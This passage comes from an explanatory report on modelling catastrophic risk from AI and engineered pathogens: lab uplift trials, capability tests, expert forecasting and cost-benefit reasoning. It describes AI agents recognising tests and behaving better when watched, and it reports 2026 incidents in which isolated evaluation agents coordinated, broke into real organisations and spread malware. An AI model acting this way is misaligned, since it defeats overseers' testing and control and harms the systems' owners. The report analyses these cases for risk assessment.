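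In a simple chain, halving the probability of any step halves the total, so the calculation doesn't show which step matters most, although people often hope a model will. The steps do differ in how uncertain they are and how easily someone could change them. In Carlsmith's argument, raising the second premise from 80% to certainty would increase the total by a quarter, while raising the fifth from 40% to certainty would multiply it by 2.5. Learning more about the fifth premise is therefore more useful for finding out whether 5% is far too low.

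Bates's survey points to much the same step, whether a misaligned AGI would gain enough power to take control from humanity. The average answer was 57% overall but 75.9% among the 14 people who called themselves experts. Bates thinks this question explains almost all of the difference between the overall total of 18.7% and the experts' total of 29.6%. But using the experts' answer for this step alone raises the overall total only to 24.9%, which accounts for a little over half of the difference. Funders could still use this comparison to see where research could do most to settle the disagreement, even if both totals were wrong.

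A model can also show where to put a safeguard. Blocking one of several routes to harm may achieve very little, because attackers can switch to another, so a safeguard protects more if it blocks a step that every route shares. A fault tree shows this with its AND and OR gates, but only for routes the analyst has thought of.

A funder can compare the effects of two safeguards without knowing the total expected damage, but needs a rough estimate of that total to decide whether to pay for either. If one safeguard halves the expected damage and another cuts it by a tenth, the first prevents five times as much harm whether the total is $10 million a year or $1 billion. But if the first costs $50 million a year, it would prevent $5 million of damage a year at the lower total and $500 million at the higher one.

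## Do laboratory trials and capability tests measure the risk?

Researchers who model AI-assisted biological attacks need a figure for uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in a working laboratory to measure the uplift novices got from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that novices with AI completed the main tasks slightly less often than novices without it. Yet AI models were already outscoring most virologists on written questions about laboratory work.

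### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour lesson in using AI.

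The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met a fixed standard.

The five tasks modelled parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were core tasks, and a participant had to succeed at all three to succeed on the trial's main measure. The trial used a safer stand-in virus that cannot replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the success rates for single tasks.

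| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. Experts and superforecasters had predicted much higher rates, 27% and 12%, in a companion survey. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

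With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Given how few succeeded without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

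The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

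### An estimate of 1.4 times

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result, but the two intervals describe different things.)

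The same model gives a ratio of 1.3 for completing all three core tasks, even though the AI group did slightly worse on that measure, with 4 successes against 5. The model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so good results in growing cells raise the estimates for assembling DNA. That assumption is reasonable when there are so few data, but anyone who rejects it has only the raw counts to go on.

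People who succeeded at one core task tended to succeed at the others, so it would also be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each task and conclude that AI nearly triples the chance of completing all three. If success at each task had been independent, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but that rule explains only part of the difference. Many causal models multiply separate rates in this way, which here would have greatly underestimated how many novices could complete all three tasks.

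METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published reflections by a researcher who helped run the trial. He considers the baseline one of its most useful results, because people had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI. About one in fifteen novices completed the core tasks with only the internet. That figure will make a later trial that finds a larger effect easier to interpret.

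### What the conditions of the trial left out

A real attacker would have to find a laboratory, equipment and materials, all of which Active Site supplied. Hong and colleagues also simplified the DNA task, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The AI models had their safety filters switched off. A success rate of 5% therefore does not mean that one novice in twenty could make a dangerous virus.

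Other conditions probably made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants could not study outside their sessions, as a determined person could. Many never learned to use the AI models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, within that group, neither how much people used AI nor how many images they uploaded predicted success in growing cells.

A free laboratory affects both groups, so it may change the success rates much more than the ratio between them. Better AI models would affect the ratio directly. Most participants' work relied on models released by June 2025, and newer ones arrived only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst the most advanced AI could do.

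Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR's researcher reports that the existing trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four leading AI models during it. He wants new trials about every six months. Their results would still lag behind the newest models, but by months instead of a year or more.

### Tests on which AI beats virologists

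The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment has failed. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the best AI model in the original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialties. METR's researcher notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants in the Active Site trial, outperformed 94% of the experts.

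The test's developers have since updated it. For the July 2026 version, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images. The report describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Newer tests require AI to do more than answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, on tasks that combine biology with programming. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot followed to assemble DNA in a real laboratory. The robot did the part that novices in the Active Site trial had to do by hand, so a lack of manual skill may be less of a barrier where such robots are available.

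AI can help novices a great deal with tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models were from about the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so their age cannot explain why the laboratory results were so much weaker. But accuracy on questions and completion of a long project are different measures, so the two ratios should not be expected to match.

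Even recent AI agents have trouble with some decisions that experimental work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

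Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, the company that built the test. They based the criteria on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different choice that was just as good. Still, an attacker without experience would not know which hint to give.

### Why written tests and laboratory work diverge

One explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words. A novice can read that cells should look healthy and still not recognise healthy ones. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone do the work conveys things that text does not.

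In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose new ones takes years. They argue that people who want to cause harm may need only the easier skills. All three work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

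The trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But few participants in either group managed the other core tasks, and those tasks used a safer virus in a laboratory somebody else had equipped. Eight weeks may be too short, since a person working alone could lose much of that time to one unnoticed mistake. Written tests of AI models leave out practical problems such as waiting for cells to grow or running out of materials.

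Bad advice was another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. They looked at the DNA task, where participants had to choose components and a method before doing any work by hand.

Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right components, but only 12 (21%) completed the task. Lack of manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than this rate suggests. The notebooks showed that many people had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right components and a method that could work, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41%.

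Those 29 people were probably more careful or more able than the rest, so the others might not have matched them even with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues show that part of the failure happened at a stage where an AI model could have done most of the work. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Repeating the trial could therefore show more uplift even if novices' manual skills were no better.

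### From ability to harm

A low score on a capability test can be strong evidence of safety. If an attacker would need an AI model to answer certain questions correctly, and the model cannot, then the attacker cannot currently use it to cause harm in that way. But a high score shows only that one obstacle is gone. A METR researcher writes that companies used to rely on AI models scoring below experts to help rule out risks, but could no longer do so after the models overtook experts on most biology tests.

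A saturated test, one on which the leading models score near the maximum, is even less informative. If two models both score 98%, the test can't show whether one is far more capable on harder problems. Developers can write harder questions, but scores on those still wouldn't show how many people want to use the model to cause harm, or whether anyone would stop them.

Jackson and colleagues therefore want assessors to connect measurements of ability to a model of how harm arises in society. Which group an assessor tests can matter more than the average uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 novices and 10 trained biologists attempt an attack, and that each novice has a 0.001% chance of success and each biologist a 5% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 from the novices and 0.5 from the biologists.

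If AI made novices ten times as likely to succeed, the total would rise from 0.51 to 0.6. If it made the biologists only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total would rise to 0.71. With more novices or fewer biologists, the increase from helping novices could be the larger one. The Active Site trial has no results for trained biologists, and METR's researcher expects trials with them to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success in new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

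Defences can also change the total. If a supplier refuses a suspicious order or doctors contain an outbreak early, greater ability in the laboratory may lead to little extra harm. AI might also help the supplier and the doctors. A trial that compares two groups of novices does not measure these effects.

Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which an AI system's competence and its incompetence each create hazards. For example, an agent that would fail a capability test could cause harm by running a water system badly.

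### AI models that recognise a test

Tests of how an AI system will behave on its own have an additional problem, because some systems can tell when they are being tested and may adjust their behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see it misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. If they run 200 tests, there is a 37% chance that they will see no misbehaviour. By the 3/*n* rule they would then be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.5%, although it is 5% in real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would only bring their estimate closer to 0.5%.

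This flaw does not affect the arithmetic for the Active Site trial, because cells do not behave differently when they are observed. For AI agents, testers can try to make the test more like real use, or check the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test. Neither is a complete solution, since a model might do this without any sign of it in the written reasoning. OpenAI says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

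### The breaches of 2026

Some AI agents misbehaved badly during tests anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

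Anthropic disclosed a separate set of breaches at the end of July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's AI models entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

These were near misses only in a limited sense. Nobody has shown that any of them was close to causing a global catastrophe, but in each case a barrier that ought to help prevent one failed. They bear directly on several assumptions in models of AI risk:

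- Isolation: An assessor can no longer assume that an agent will stay inside its test environment because its developer intended it to. Human error was part of the cause in Anthropic's case, but people will also make errors with more capable systems.
- Detection: Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that it found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A model that assumes developers notice such behaviour at once is too optimistic.
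- Independence: Hundreds of agents acted together. An analyst who treats every copy as a separate risk, and expects most to behave well when a few do not, could badly underestimate the damage.
- Motive: The agents did not need a wish to harm anyone. On METR's account they caused harm while pursuing an aim connected with their test, which resembles Price's furniture factory on a very small scale.

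The incidents provide much less evidence about the later premises in Carlsmith's argument, such as humanity's permanent loss of power, and they caused far less damage than the trillion dollars in his argument. OpenAI also moved to contain its agents once it identified them, so their attack is weak evidence about whether people could stop a far more capable system that was trying to stay in control.

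Counting the incidents does not give a probability either. The agents influenced one another, so the 700 failures among 1,200 agents (58%) were not independent observations. Counting evaluations instead would require knowing how many similar ones ended without a breach, and companies cannot report breaches they failed to notice. The companies have also had reason to change their safeguards since, so the rate in 2026 may not apply to 2027.

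The breaches can still change what someone believes. Suppose a sceptic gives a 5% probability to the claim that developers will lose control of much more capable AI. She should raise her estimate to about 10% if she thinks the breaches were twice as likely with the claim true as with it false, and to about 34% if she thinks they were ten times as likely. She has to judge that ratio herself, and someone who blames the breaches mostly on careless test design will choose a low one.

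Better records would help, as they would in pathogen laboratories. If companies reported every attempt by an AI model to leave its test environment, including those that safeguards stopped, analysts could estimate how often isolation fails, though not how often such a failure leads to something much worse.

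## Can expert forecasts be trusted?

Models of pathogen risk and AI risk both need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how often someone able to make a dangerous virus would choose to release it. Analysts usually ask experts for these numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such forecasts since 2022, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### The 2022 tournament

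The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, shared their reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The gap was wider for natural and engineered pathogens combined. Bridget Williams reports a median extinction risk of 1.01% among experts on biological risk, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. The experts were especially worried about engineered pathogens.

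The figure of 1.01% comes from only seven people. Fourteen people, including eight graduate students, answered at the start, but half did not complete the final survey. The institute recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and it told a commenter that they were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference.

The organisers also kept the question of human extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament, because written arguments about it might help an attacker. Participants instead answered it in a survey, without giving reasons. Some of the very low answers may have come from people refusing to take the question seriously, but nobody asked the follow-up questions that would have shown this. Beard and colleagues describe interviews by David Manheim in which infectious-disease specialists tended to dismiss the possibility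 of a disease killing a billion people until he pressed them for reasons.

Participants did debate smaller disasters, but they could not agree on what to count. For a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, teams mostly used a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters gave a lower chance because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease monitoring. For biological weapons, they disagreed about whether to include failed attempts. Most counted only successful attacks, so their historical rate for most of these questions was zero.

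Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views much. This was perhaps because participants had too little time for AI among dozens of other questions, so the institute organised a second study on AI alone.

### Why two groups differed 250-fold

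In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, over eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

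The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how much experts differ in general. The gap is more useful for studying why two informed groups can disagree so strongly. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding seems a poor explanation for their disagreement.

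The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For example, a worried participant might put the risk at 25% and see a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to her current one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Rosenberg and colleagues use this example to illustrate the better cruxes, which were 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

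One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain until 2030 whatever METR found. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, so the breaches of 2026 would be a good reason to ask them again.

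The two groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
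- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond

The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The 250-fold gap is therefore partly a disagreement about timing. Some of the agreement over the longer period arises because the thousand-year question also counted outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe, including the death of half the population and very low human well-being.

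Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Both assumptions rest on real historical patterns, and the participants had no agreed way to decide which pattern AI would follow.

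The sceptics were also more worried than a forecast of 0.12% might suggest. Several thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25% chance. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still want the same safeguards.

### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

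By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute published its accuracy report that September and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, which scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts had given it 8.6%, which scores 0.84.

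One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results that AI models achieved on three standard tests. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. A single underestimate of the pace of AI could explain all four low forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be.

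On subjects other than AI, superforecasters and experts both overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be by 2024 and, by a wide margin, how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of the tournament's participants would.

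Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Taking a median reduces error when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but it can't do much about a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating AI's progress in mathematics.

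### Giving accurate people more weight

If some forecasters are better than others, an analyst might give the better ones more weight, but she first needs to know how well calibrated they are. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is not enough. Someone who knows that it rains on a third of days can forecast a 33% chance of rain every day and be well calibrated, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

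In calibration weighting, the analyst asks each expert test questions whose answers she can check. She then gives more weight to experts whose answers were well calibrated and informative. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 10%, their plain average is 5.5%. If the first gets three times the weight of the second, the weighted average is 3.25%.

In the tournament, this would have made little difference to the extinction estimates. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accurate forecasters were about as worried as the inaccurate ones, so accuracy on these questions gives little reason to prefer either side.

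Even a stronger correlation would not have settled whether the long-term forecasts can be trusted. People can improve at short-term forecasting because they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody gets that feedback on forecasts about 2100. The scored questions also favored people who expected little change, an expectation that is about right in most years but would be badly wrong in the year of a global catastrophe.

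More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. These results will show how well the forecasters do over eight years, which is a better test than three years but far short of the 78 years their extinction estimates cover.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

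The institute has also studied the smaller and nearer danger of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In its *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, 46 specialists gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk in 2028, and 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A group of 22 leading generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

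Experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard. The first was to keep the leading AI models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The second was to require by law that sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and orders.

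If the two median forecasts are right, the safeguards would lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that would save at least 850 lives a year on average. But the same people estimated both the risk and the effect of the safeguards, and nobody has measured that effect.

The experts also misjudged how soon their condition, AI matching the top virologists, would be met. Most expected this only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

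Anyone who took the conditional forecast literally should then have raised their estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 people later in 2025, before they knew the Active Site results, the median was again 0.3%. The later question was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different samples, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. People may imagine a dramatic change in the world when asked about a future test score, then find that the world looks much the same when an AI model achieves it. Either way, an official shouldn't assume that passing the test has multiplied the danger by five.

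*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which considers attackers who act alone, also points in a similar direction. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped more science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and to plan attacks. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. Because the report they reviewed contained the author's own estimates, their agreement is weaker support than independent forecasts would be.

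### The spread behind a median of 0.3%

Forecasts varied widely around the median of 0.3%. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of forecasts spanned a factor of 200. The lower figure implies an average of one such outbreak every 20,000 years, and the higher figure one every century. The July study's charts show 95% confidence intervals for its medians. These intervals show how precisely a sample of 46 people estimates the median, and they can be narrow even when individual experts disagree strongly.

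A funder who trusted all 77 forecasters equally would want the mean of their estimates, since the highest estimates imply the most deaths. A quarter of the forecasters gave at least 1%, another quarter at least 0.3%, and a third quarter at least 0.005%, so the mean is at least about 0.33% even if the rest gave zero. It would be much higher if a few people gave 10% or 20%.

Medians also behave badly when an analyst combines them. Suppose three people estimate the two steps of an attack:

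| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the median estimates for each step gives 25%, but multiplying each person's own estimates and then taking the median of the three results gives 9%. Multiplying the medians can also give a figure that is too low. If the three people's estimates for the two steps were 20% and 80%, 80% and 20%, and 20% and 20%, multiplying the medians would give 4%, while the median of their individual results would be 16%. An analyst who wants to know what a typical forecaster believes about the whole attack should multiply each person's estimates before taking the median.

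Adding medians causes a similar problem, which may help explain a puzzle from the tournament. The experts gave a much higher total risk from pathogens than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave similar estimates for laboratory escapes and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that people may have failed to connect their totals with the separate routes, or that the experts feared routes the institute hadn't asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Different experts may also have feared different routes. If three experts each gave 1% to a different route and zero to the other two, the median for every route would be zero, although all three put the total at 1%.

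### What forecasters expected from the Active Site trial

The survey of 77 people also produced forecasts that could be checked directly against an experiment. Before the results of Active Site's trial with laboratory novices were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

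| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected too much, and the virologists, who know the work best, made the largest errors. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so their larger errors could be partly chance. For the AI group, the difference between their forecast and everyone else's was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.065).

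Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do in mathematics and on virology questions, but they overestimated how much it would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. An official therefore can't correct expert forecasts by always moving them up or down. The superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did on both the tournament's AI questions and the trial, so they were less accurate about the AI tests and more accurate about the trial. This looks more like a general expectation of slow change than special insight into either subject.

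After learning the results, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the yearly outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

There is a good reason for these changes to be small, even after such a large surprise. The institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidental releases, and a trial with novices provides almost no evidence about accidents in professional laboratories. It also doesn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. Even if 25% of novices succeeded with AI in a later trial, compared with 5% without it, forecasters thought the yearly outbreak risk would rise only to 0.7%. At a success rate of 50%, their median forecast was 1.3%.

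Their estimates of the outbreak risk were also noticeably closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that evidence builds consensus. But participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may have just moved their estimates closer to everyone else's. That kind of agreement makes the group look more certain without making its forecasts more accurate.

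The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would be a weak test of the 7% forecast, because even if that were the true rate, chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points in either direction. The forecasters had just overestimated AI and may have corrected too far, since newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices in 2025.

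Similar doubts apply when modellers use language models in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues note promising work in which the models' risk estimates correlated strongly with those of human experts. But when human groups disagree by a factor of 80 or 250, agreeing with one group shows little about a model's accuracy. Correlation can also hide a large error, because a model that gave ten times the experts' figure for every risk would correlate with them perfectly.

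### Waiting for the answer

Ten years without an epidemic would do little to settle the argument over whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of such a decade is 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, if it is 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 47% chance after those ten years. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one, and AI and biotechnology will have changed radically long before then.

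A single human-caused epidemic would be much more informative, favouring the higher figure by about five to one. But people would have to agree that humans had caused it, and they still disagree about whether humans caused COVID-19. For some questions about laboratory escapes, the tournament's organisers planned to ask a panel how likely it was that a pathogen had come from a laboratory. If the panel said 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event. The forecasts could then be scored, but the scores would depend on another set of expert opinions.

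Williams suggests asking more questions that will be answered soon, such as how many companies voluntarily screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar for AI by repeatedly surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. They also forecast smaller harms from AI, financial losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The answers to these smaller questions could show within a few years which members better understood AI's ordinary harms and how governments react to them. The tournament's first 38 answers did not settle whether forecasters who do better on such questions also deserve more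 trust about catastrophes.

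## How to decide when the estimates are unreliable

Officials often have to choose a policy before anyone can tell which forecasters were right. Suppose a government could buy a safeguard that halves the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for an outbreak of about this size ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year. The safeguard would save an average of 2.5 lives a year at the lower figure and 500 at the higher one.

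Suppose also that the safeguard costs $100 million a year and that the government will pay up to $10 million to save a life. The lives saved are then worth either $25 million or $5 billion a year.

### Expected value

Someone who follows the expected-value rule multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. She would reject the safeguard if the risk were 0.005% and buy it if the risk were 1%. Her choice changes at 0.02%, where the safeguard saves ten lives a year and its benefit equals its cost.

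An official who doesn't know which figure is right can average them. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the average risk is about 0.5%, and the safeguard saves about 250 lives a year. She should buy it even if she thinks the higher figure has only a 2% chance of being right. The best argument for averaging is that it takes into account the size of each possible mistake. Here, buying the safeguard needlessly wastes $75 million a year, while wrongly rejecting it loses $4.9 billion.

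Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* that the logarithmic score gives unsure forecasters a reason to report the high end of their range. The distortion is smaller than this suggests, because a forecaster who thinks 0.005% and 1% are equally likely to be the right probability gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the two, about 0.5%, rather than 1%. An expected-value calculation needs the same average.

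The main objection is that even a careful calculation can depend on a poorly supported estimate. In its 2014 brief, the Future of Humanity Institute valued all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion. It assumed a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe, spread evenly over a century, that would destroy a tenth of that value. This gives an expected loss of at least $200 billion a year. But the 10% came from the informal 2008 Oxford survey, and if the true risk were a thousand times lower, the expected loss would be $200 million a year.

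### Tiny chances of enormous losses

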